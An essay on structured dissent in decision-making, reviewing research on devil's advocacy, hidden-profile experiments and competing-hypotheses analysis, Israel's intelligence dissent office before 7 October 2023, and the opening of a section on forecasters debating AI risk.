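If Nickerson is right about confirmation bias, dialectical inquiry should have an advantage, because it gives a group a second explanation that the evidence could support. Researchers argued for years about whether it does. Many of their early experiments had no live debate. They started from the "expert approach", in which a manager decides based on a staff expert's plan, and added either a critique of the plan or a counter-plan. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984), for example, participants read the material or watched it on videotape, then proposed strategies for a company.

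Other early experiments used tasks that had right answers. Participants predicted a number from several clues that were imperfectly related to it, much as an analyst might predict sales from price and advertising. But Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, and they doubted that the earlier experiments had set up the two methods properly.

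A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies, so it can detect effects too small to show up clearly in a single study. Schwenk (1989) used one to settle the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found in a second meta-analysis, published in 1990, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

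That result doesn't prove that opposition made the difference. Someone who reads a plan and a critique has more analysis than someone who reads only the plan, so a second expert who supported the plan might also have helped. Similarly, a group that follows a devil's advocacy procedure has a structured meeting as well as an objector.

Later experiments compared the two methods in live groups. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, used a case problem and had some groups meet in person and others through computers. Together with the two experiments that included managers, they give no consistent winner:

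| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Quality of decisions | Neither |
| Chanin and Simko | Spending on factories and research | Dialectical inquiry |
| Stone and colleagues | Quality of assumptions, and time taken | Devil's advocacy had better assumptions; dialectical inquiry was faster |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Number of alternatives, and quality of the recommendation | Devil's advocacy |

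Valacich and Schwenk found, surprisingly, that devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives than groups given a ready-made counter-plan, possibly because a counter-plan turns the discussion into a choice between two options, while a critique leaves the group to look for other options itself. In Kabul, a counter-plan based on Ahmadi being an aid worker would have been very useful, but one based on him being a smuggler might have wasted the cell's time.

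In the same experiment, groups that met through computers came up with more alternatives than groups that met in person and were happier with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. This matters for teams whose members are in different places, as the Kabul team's were.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after the first well-known study of dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy tended to do better in experiments, but case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The participants were mostly students in the experiments and practising managers in the field, and the experiments left out leadership, which clearly played a part in the field. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. But a company that tries dialectical inquiry and likes the result can't know how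 it would have done with a devil's advocate, so the field studies are weaker evidence about which method is better.

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a random sample of the research on 12 techniques that intelligence analysts use. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. He also ran an experiment with 21 graduate students, which confirmed two of his other findings but not the one about conflict. No newer meta-analysis of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry appears to have replaced Schwenk's.

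### Problems that no member can solve alone

To find out whether opposition leads to correct decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer that groups usually miss. Psychologists call one such task a hidden profile. Some facts are known to every member and others to only one, and the unshared facts point to the right option. No member can identify that option alone, but the group can if its members pool their facts.

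Stasser and Titus (1985) discuss a simple case in which a group of three chooses between options A and B, with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B. If all the facts are equally important, A is better. But suppose that everyone knows all four facts for B and only one of the facts for A, and that the other six are divided among the members:

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
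| First member | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Second member | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Third member | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| The group together | All seven | All four | A |

If the members vote before discussing the choice, they will choose B unanimously and be wrong. Majority rule, which Lawless recommends, doesn't help, and neither does a veto, because nobody objects. Discussion might help, but any of the three members can bring up b1, while only one can bring up a7. When members hear the facts for B repeatedly from people who agree with them, they may become more confident in the wrong answer.

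In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when some of the information favouring that option was split among members (a "hidden profile"). Several later experiments replicated this result. Minab was somewhat similar, since the analyst's note about the school never reached the official target database.

These tasks are artificial, but they show when a meeting is worth holding. Members who all know the same things have few facts to teach one another. *Group Decision-Making Under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (2007) makes the general prediction that groups will outperform both individuals and a simple vote count when their members hold different information and process it without bias.

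Stasser and Titus also expected groups that disagreed to do better, but only 12% of groups solved the problem when the information was designed to split them between two wrong options, compared with 24% when it favoured the same wrong option for everyone. However, people did not always prefer the option that their information favoured. By a later calculation, at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions, so the experiment was a poor test of disagreement.

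### The pilot experiment

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, fixed this problem by asking people what they thought before putting them into groups. Students in Munich acted as a committee choosing a long-distance pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates, C, had seven good points and three bad ones. A, B and D each had four good points and six bad ones.

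Each student learned only six facts about each candidate. C appeared to have three good points and three bad, while the others appeared to have four good and two bad. In a pretest with this partial information, 11% of students chose C. In another pretest with all the facts, 87% did.

The participants had 25 minutes to study their facts, and then wrote down their favourite candidate. The experimenters collected the fact sheets and used the answers to form groups of three with different mixes of opinion. The groups knew that members had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. They had to reach a unanimous decision. The results for 135 groups were:

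| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| All members had complete information | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped groups even when all their members were wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the available facts, versus 54%, and repeated them more often. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no facts. They shared their preferences, found that they all preferred the same candidate, and chose him.

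Some of the extra discussion was about C, and the amount a group said about C statistically accounted for the benefit of disagreement. People who can't settle on A or B have a reason to keep comparing candidates, and may then mention good points of C that the others haven't heard.

The amount of disagreement made no difference to the decisions. Groups with one dissenter chose C 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates chose it 43% of the time. This is encouraging for red teams, since it suggests one dissenter may be enough to make a group look again at its evidence.

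The benefit of disagreement among wrong opinions is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.044). If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, it would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.11). A success rate of 26% is also about what the groups would have achieved by picking one of the four names at random. Disagreement moved them away from a shared mistake, but most then made another mistake or returned to the same one.

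The benefit of having one member who favoured C is much clearer. These groups were right 62% of the time, but would have been right only a third of the time if they had adopted the view of a randomly chosen member. The member who favoured C had no more information than the others, so the groups must have found the rest of the case for C by talking. But the students chose their own favourites, and those who favoured C despite the misleading facts may have been better judges or more persuasive, which could account for some of the effect.

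Sharing all the information worked best. Groups with complete information were always right, whereas nearly two in five groups with a supporter of C were still wrong. An organisation that can give everyone all the facts should do so before it appoints an objector. This is another reason to connect the military's target databases.

### When the first judgement is right

Hidden profile experiments favour dissenters because researchers design the task so that the obvious answer is wrong, and doubting it can only help the group. Real teams face a mixture of cases, and the obvious answer may be right in most of them.

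Suppose that ten cases in every hundred are hidden profiles, and that disagreement raises a team's success rate in those cases from 7% to 26%, as in the pilot experiment. The team gains about two correct decisions. But if disagreement also leads the team to abandon the right answer in 3% of the other ninety cases, the team loses almost three and ends up worse off. The 3% is made up, and because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not test disagreement in cases where the first preference was right, we can't tell from their experiment whether the true figure is higher or lower.

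Disagreement may also affect how sure a group is. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Sniezek, in which groups whose members initially disagreed were less overconfident, and a 1993 study by Williams and Taormina, in which such groups were less likely to underestimate risks. These findings are the closest these experiments come to testing calibration. Better calibration could be as valuable as a change of decision, because a commander who is 60% sure of a target may wait for more evidence when one who is 95% sure would not.

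De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefit of disagreement for group decisions breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that lasting disagreement can make a group less close and lead members to withdraw from it. Their own participants, who met once to discuss imaginary pilots, had much less reason to take an objection personally than staff officers who have spent months on a plan.

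### Nemeth's case against the devil's advocate

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she writes that people see the value of divergent thinking but resist dissent as the way to get it. They hope a role-player will stimulate thought as a real dissenter would, without causing conflict or dislike. She calls both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry "pretend dissent".

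Nemeth and her colleagues had people hear the same arguments from either an authentic dissenter or someone assigned to play devil's advocate. The participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers classified. Those who heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for the view they already held. If this is typical, a devil's advocate could make confirmation bias worse, because the group would rehearse its answers to the advocate's objections and become more certain.

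In that experiment, participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position he argued, one known to disagree with it, and one who kept his opinion to himself. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed to a problem. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates.

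The devil's advocate who believed his own argument is the most revealing case, because his position was as sincere as the authentic dissenter's. The assignment itself must therefore have weakened his effect. Nemeth's remark in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't argue with someone who is pretending does not apply to this advocate. Perhaps listeners reasoned that he would have objected whatever he thought, and so paid less attention to his reasons.

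Nemeth's results apply to any appointed objector, including a permanent dissent office in an intelligence service or an AI system cast as a devil's advocate. They are a weaker guide to whether such an objector improves decisions. Her measures have included the thoughts people list, the solutions they propose and, in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990), the words they remember from tape-recorded lists. Thinking of ten explanations for a car's movements instead of three helps a strike cell only if it makes the cell more likely to choose the true one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make the same point when they ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

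### What an assigned objector can still do

The experiments in which assigned opposition helped are consistent with Nemeth's because they used different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues compared assigned opposition with consensus, and Valacich and Schwenk compared it with expert advice, whereas Nemeth compared it with authentic dissent. A devil's advocate could easily be better than no opposition and worse than a real dissenter. When everyone in a team agrees, there is no real dissenter, so the team has to choose between an assigned objector and none.

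An organisation can sometimes avoid this choice by picking people who already disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend this for committees, but note that the organisation must know what people think beforehand and be free to form a new group for the decision. A company's board and a strike cell both have to make many decisions with the same members. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that leaders who invite participation, or a group norm of critical discussion, might have some of the same benefits, and they call for research on substitutes for real dissent.

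The pilot task suggests how a devil's advocate might help. Suppose all three members prefer candidate A. If the advocate only says that A may be a bad choice, the others can repeat the four good points they all know. If the advocate instead asks each person for everything they know against A, each will give two different bad points, six in all, and A will no longer look like the best candidate.

That would not be enough to find C, because B and D would still look good. He would have to ask the same questions about every candidate, including the one that nobody wants, and then the group would hear C's seven good points. He can do this without believing in C or persuading anyone that he does, but he has to know which options exist. That is easier when choosing among four named pilots than when working out who an unidentified man in a white Corolla might be.

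Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not include an assigned objector in their experiment. A direct test of assigned objectors would take groups that agree on the wrong candidate and compare the effects of a member told to criticise their favourite, one told to argue for another candidate, and one told to ask everyone for facts about all four candidates. It should also include groups whose first choice is right, to show how often each kind of objector talks a group out of a good decision.

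## Intelligence services: competing hypotheses and an office for dissent

The devil's advocate suggested for the pilot task asks aloud for the facts about every candidate. Intelligence services train analysts to do something similar on paper, using a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst compares rival explanations in a table and can do this alone, without a dissenter. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own assessments.

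Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make intelligence analysts more accurate in the main experiment that tested it on them. Israel's office for dissent reportedly gave a correct warning in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, but its superiors did not act on it.

### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, set out the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, a US law of 2004 made structured techniques of this kind compulsory. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, describe eight steps:

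1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Mark how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative marks in each column. The hypothesis with the least against it is the likeliest.
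6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

The analyst works along the rows, comparing one item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from starting with a favourite hypothesis and collecting support for it. Ignoring the positive marks serves the same purpose, because a favourite with plenty of support can still rank below another hypothesis.

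The weakness is in the counting. Suppose that troops have gathered on a border, and an analyst has to decide whether they are there for an exercise (H1) or an attack (H2). One piece of evidence points strongly to an attack and three point weakly to an exercise. The figures are invented, and the four items are independent of one another:

| Evidence | Probability if H1 (exercise) | Probability if H2 (attack) | Counts against |
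|---|---|---|---|
| The army has moved blood supplies to the front | 0.1 | 0.9 | H1 |
| The president is on holiday | 0.6 | 0.4 | H2 |
| State newspapers are calm | 0.6 | 0.4 | H2 |
| Some reservists have gone home | 0.6 | 0.4 | H2 |

H1 has one item against it and H2 has three, so ACH favours H1, the exercise. Scoring the blood supplies as −2 and the other items as −1 doesn't change the result, because H1 then has two points against it and H2 still has three.

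Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio, gives the opposite answer. The blood supplies are 9 times as likely before an attack, while each weak item is 1.5 times as likely during an exercise. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds of an attack are 9 / 1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. It would take six weak items to outweigh the blood supplies.

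Ignoring supporting evidence causes a separate problem. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis fits four items of evidence very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth, so it scores −2. A rival that is almost unrelated to the evidence, apart from one mild conflict, scores −1 and ranks higher. They also show that three analysts who agree about the evidence can reach three different rankings because they draw the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent" in different places.

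ACH also has two gaps that matter for judging danger. It has no step for estimating how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in, and it encourages analysts to treat each row of evidence separately, although two items may have the same cause. The Kabul strike cell's signs all seemed strong because of the first one, and a table that listed them in five rows could have repeated the mistake.

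### A test with fifty British analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) re-examines an experiment by Mandel and colleagues, using the analysts' written notes. The two papers therefore amount to a single test.

Fifty analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with 14 months' experience on average, had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and were told to use it. The others could work however they liked, and took the course afterwards.

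The researchers calculated the right answer with Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent. This gave the man a 46% chance of being from the Conda tribe, 31% from the Dengo, 15% from the Bango and 8% from the Acanda.

| | Used ACH | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all 12 traits | 92% | 68% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 whose notes allowed a check |
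| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error for each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |

The differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. ACH made analysts more thorough and much better at judging which traits were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, against 0.17 for the other analysts. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

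The sizes of the tribes may be part of the reason. The Acanda make up only 5% of the population, but an analyst who combined all 12 traits perfectly and ignored the sizes would have put them first, at 36%, and the Conda second, at 33%. Only three of the 25 analysts who used ACH took the sizes into account.

Neither group did well. Choosing a tribe at random would have been right 25% of the time. An analyst who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 13 percentage points, whereas the real analysts' errors averaged 23 points.

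Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. The evidence that it does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help, because the untrained group's lead in accuracy was not statistically significant. More worryingly, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, and the method seems to have distracted analysts from the sizes of the tribes.

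A supporter of ACH could reply that most of the group did not really use it. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. So the experiment is a better test of teaching ACH than of its scoring rule, but an intelligence service still needs to know whether the teaching works before it pays for the course.

The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem would succeed on a hard one. This is not quite convincing, because the task gave everyone the four hypotheses. All 25 untrained analysts identified all four, so ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses, could not improve on what they did. In Kabul, that was the step that might have helped, because it could have produced a second explanation.

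The other experiments are no more encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. The study had just 24 participants, and the experienced ones had shown less bias to begin with. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and found no significant effect on confirmation bias. Her groups were also small. The possibility that somebody was lying had the largest effect on how far her participants believed a piece of information.

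Mandel took part in several of the experiments on ACH, so tests by researchers with no stake in the dispute would be useful. But the method's supporters have even less evidence. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH "highly effective" without citing any.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers after they had finished. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst had answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, they subtracted 5 points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%.

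These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the right answers were all fairly close to 25% and any procedure that pulled extreme answers towards the middle would have helped. Correcting the sums only brought the analysts' error close to the 13 points they could have achieved by answering 25% every time. Averaging random numbers also reduced their error by a similar proportion.

But the average of the analysts' answers did contain information. Its error was below 13 points, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as the researchers included more analysts, whereas averaging more random numbers brought no such improvement. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three people, so a service would not need 50 analysts for every question. Mandel and colleagues also cite a classified US prediction market, in which analysts' combined forecasts were substantially more accurate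 than those produced by conventional analysis on the same questions.

Averaging people's estimates helps only when they make different mistakes, so it would not have helped the Kabul strike cell much. An organisation could ask people in different places for their estimates before they talk to each other, which would also show how much they disagree.

### Adding AI to the method

No controlled test of ACH with working analysts appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has mostly built tools or tested language models. *GroundWork* (2026) presents software that lets an analyst write two competing five-year judgements, lay out the arguments for each, and use AI to check them against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether analysts would find the software useful but not whether it would make their judgements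 more accurate.

*Before the Action* (2026) includes ACH among several analytic techniques in a benchmark of how well language models discover hypotheses. Discovering hypotheses is a sensible part of the job to give to a machine, because ACH requires a complete list of explanations but gives little help in thinking of them. An analyst who has overlooked the right explanation can't correct the omission by scoring the others carefully.

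A model can also introduce bias of its own. In experiments reported in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), people changed their answers to agree with a language model's guess, but their overall accuracy did not improve. When the guess was wrong, people who also saw arguments were more accurate than those who did not. The accuracy figures are out of date because the model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. However, people may defer even more to a model that is usually right.

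*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes generative AI as a co-author of analysts' reasoning because it can produce hypotheses as well as sort data. If one model proposes the hypotheses, selects the evidence and fills in the table comparing them, the analyst has a neat table that reflects only one opinion. It would be safer for the analyst to write down a probability first and for a second system to look for missing explanations.

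### Israel's office for dissent

In 1973 Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt did not want a war, and it interpreted signs of an attack to fit that belief. The next year, on an inquiry's recommendation, military intelligence created a department to check and contradict its assessments, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, a commentary written a month after the 2023 attack. The department is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, which is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite turned out to be true".

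The office's staff worked inside military intelligence and saw the same material as the research branch whose conclusions they disputed. This gave them an advantage over outside critics, because they could point to particular reports. Al Majalla remarks that constantly contradicting colleagues in their own service was not a great career path, though some of the staff, including Yaakov Amidror and Amos Gilad, went on to prominent careers in Israeli security.

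By 2023 the head of the Israeli office could write to senior decision-makers in the army and the government, and speak at meetings with the head of military intelligence. The office had therefore solved a problem that the American red team at Central Command could not solve in 2013, when it struggled to get its objections past the planners.

But Al Majalla says that senior officials had in effect stopped listening to the office because its assessments were rarely correct. As the commentary points out, an office that always contradicts a competent service will be wrong most of the time.

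A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a major attack in any month is 1%, and that the office warns before 90% of attacks but also in 30% of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of an attack is about 3% instead of 1%, and about 33 of every 34 warnings are false alarms. Officials would understandably grow tired of them, but a tripled risk of war should justify checking the border again. If the office had warned every month, they would have been right to ignore it. No public record shows how often it warned in quiet years, so outsiders can't tell which case was closer to the truth.

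### The warnings before 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. They overran more than 22 villages, by the count in *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024). What Israeli officials knew beforehand has come out in pieces, and the evidence varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The head of the dissent office warned four times in September | His own letter of 3 December, quoted on Israeli television |
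| A sergeant warned that Hamas's attack plan was becoming real | Emails quoted in the press |
| Officials explained away five signs on the last night | Press account of what army investigators found |
| Egypt warned the Israeli prime minister in person | Egypt's account, which his office denied |
| The army assumed that Hamas was not preparing for a large war | The army's own published findings |

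The officer wrote in the letter that he had tried to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at an annual intelligence assessment on the 26th and before the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

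He wrote the letter after the attack and had an obvious interest in having been right. But he gave dates and said the notes had gone to many people, so an inquiry could easily check his account.

He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery. The published extracts give no date and do not mention a mass assault through the fence, so a general who accepted his argument might have prepared for rocket attacks.

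A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was much more specific. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes from an email that the sergeant, identified only as "V", sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior officers shortly before the attack. V wrote that Hamas's plan was no longer just on paper and that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel had responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

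In September 2026 the Israeli army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). He argues that the army is punishing him for wider failures, according to court files described in *'Targeted killing'* (Ganot, 2026).

Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also raised the alarm. Officers threatened one of them with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about an attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The article blames a hierarchy with little respect for women and junior ranks.

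The last chance to recognise the threat came the night before the attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the signs included dozens of SIM cards being activated in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officials found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack.

This was the reverse of the error in Kabul, where the strike cell made too much of weak signs. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night was 1 in 1,000, and each of the five signs was twice as likely before an attack as on other nights. If the signs were independent, they multiplied the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raised the chance to about 3%. An official who dismissed them one by one would still have thought it was 1 in 1,000. Some of the signs could have had a common cause, such as an exercise,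 in which case the chance would be lower than 3%.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might not have helped. According to the US government's handbook, evidence compatible with all the hypotheses is unimportant. The SIM cards were compatible with both an exercise and an attack, so an analyst who followed this advice might have deleted them from the table, even if they were twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise.

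### What the army found when it investigated itself

The army published the first findings of its internal investigation in February 2025. According to the English summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army had misunderstood Hamas for decades and assumed that it was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Hamas had encouraged this belief by systematically deceiving Israel. "We did not even imagine such a scenario," an official told reporters, according to the German broadcaster DW.

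The findings also included a lack of critical internal review of intelligence estimates, according to a summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025). Yet military intelligence had had an office for that purpose since 1974. If the head's letter is accurate, somebody did review the estimate critically, but nobody had a duty to respond.

Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's chief of staff had known nothing about "Jericho Wall", the Israeli name for a Hamas attack plan that military intelligence had obtained. The pieces of the case were scattered among different people, as facts are in a hidden profile. The dissent office had a strategic argument, and the sergeant had evidence that Hamas was training for the plan.

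Israel National News reports that a committee under Sami Turgeman, a reserve general, then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations. The army released the committee's main findings in November 2025. Lappin (2025) reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that the committee named six primary causes, of which failures of intelligence and of the army's basic concept of Hamas came first.

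All of this comes from the army's account of its own conduct. When it published its first findings, an independent state inquiry was still blocked. The army is well placed to know what happened but has less reason to dwell on the government's choices, which *Bringing Politics Back In* treats as the neglected part of the explanation. Al Majalla similarly argues that Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, had directed attention towards Iran and away from the Palestinians. If politicians do not ask about Gaza, a dissent office may produce assessments of it that interest nobody in charge.

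### Why trust in the fence made the warnings easier to dismiss

The barrier around Gaza cost about $1 billion. It had cameras and remotely operated machine guns, and sent an electronic signal to the division's headquarters whenever someone touched it. According to Al Majalla, officials reasoned that Hamas could not get through the fence and therefore would not try. In its own findings, the army listed overreliance on surveillance technology among the failures.

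The sensors could detect a person at the fence but not Hamas's plans for the next month, so a quiet fence was weak evidence that no attack was coming. Similarly, the lack of a warning from Maven was weak evidence that Minab's data were sound. Hamas also appears to have used drones to disable part of the remote system, and it attacked the headquarters that was supposed to respond to the signals.

Israel seemed to have two layers of protection, since the fence was expected to stop an attack that intelligence missed. Suppose intelligence misses one attack in ten and the fence fails to stop one in ten. If the two failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if analysts rule out an attack through the fence because they trust it, they will miss the attacks designed to get through it, and as many as one in ten could succeed. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain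 of Failures on October 7* reports that the later review found critical weaknesses in both early warning and border defences.

### Standing dissent, or dissent without power

One reading of the Israeli case is that permanent dissent does not work, because people learn to discount an official who has to disagree, and the official may lose heart or exaggerate. The office's declining influence fits this reading, as do the laboratory findings that assigned objectors stimulate less thought than authentic ones.

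But the sergeant and the camera operators were authentic dissenters. Nobody had told them to object, and they had direct evidence. Their superiors dismissed them too, so the office's permanent role can't be the whole explanation. The office may even have done harm if senior officers assumed it would catch their mistakes and so felt less need to listen to a sergeant, but there is no evidence either way.

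The other reading, that dissent fails when it has no power over decisions, fits the case better. The office's objection was correct in outline and reached the right people two weeks before the attack, but they were not required to act on it.

It is harder to say what power would have helped. A veto can stop a drone strike, but before 7 October there was no operation to stop, because the prevailing belief was that nothing needed to be done. The office would have needed the power to make the army act, for example by sending more troops to the border. In the earlier invented example, the office warns in almost a third of all months, so the army would have had extra troops there much of the time. Commanders with other fronts to defend would soon have taken that power away.

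A power to demand a check would have taken much less effort. With it, the office could have required the research branch to state in writing what it would expect to see if Hamas were preparing an attack, and whether anyone had seen it. To answer honestly, the branch would have had to mention the attack plan, the training and the camera operators' reports, and its answer would have gone to people who did not know about them. Gerber's proposal that US planners record why they reject a red team's findings would work in much the same way.

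That conclusion rests largely on one officer's letter. If the office had sent similar notes every autumn, the first reading would look much stronger. Checking the office's archive could show which reading is right, since the notes presumably still exist and it is now known which years were quiet.

Three months after the attack, Michael (2024) still called such supervision indispensable in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a Hebrew history of the office. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, asks more broadly whether the structures of Israel's security establishment are fit for purpose and whether alternatives are possible. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, reports that military intelligence is now moving its people closer to the battlefield and trying to overcome the arrogance that contributed to the failure. This could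 bring a sergeant's warning to a commander sooner, but the commander could still call it imaginary unless he was also required to check it.

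## Forecasters who debated the risk from AI

People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't find out within weeks who is right, the way Israel did in its intelligence dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has run two projects to test whether debate helps settle the question. Participants estimated the risk, debated it for weeks or months with people who disagreed, and then estimated it again.

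The forecasters' risk estimates hardly changed. Debate may still have improved their judgement, but this can't be checked because nobody knows the right answer. Agreement wouldn't have proved much either, since the two sides could have converged on a wrong estimate. The second project did, however, identify what evidence would change each side's mind, and some of the first project's short-term forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

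### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, whose record of accuracy comes from forecasting events a year or two ahead. The other 80 were experts, 32 of them in AI and most of the rest in nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. There were prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive but false argument would earn nothing. Forecasts about 2100 can't yet be scored for accuracy, so participants also predicted what others would forecast, which the organisers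 could check straight away.

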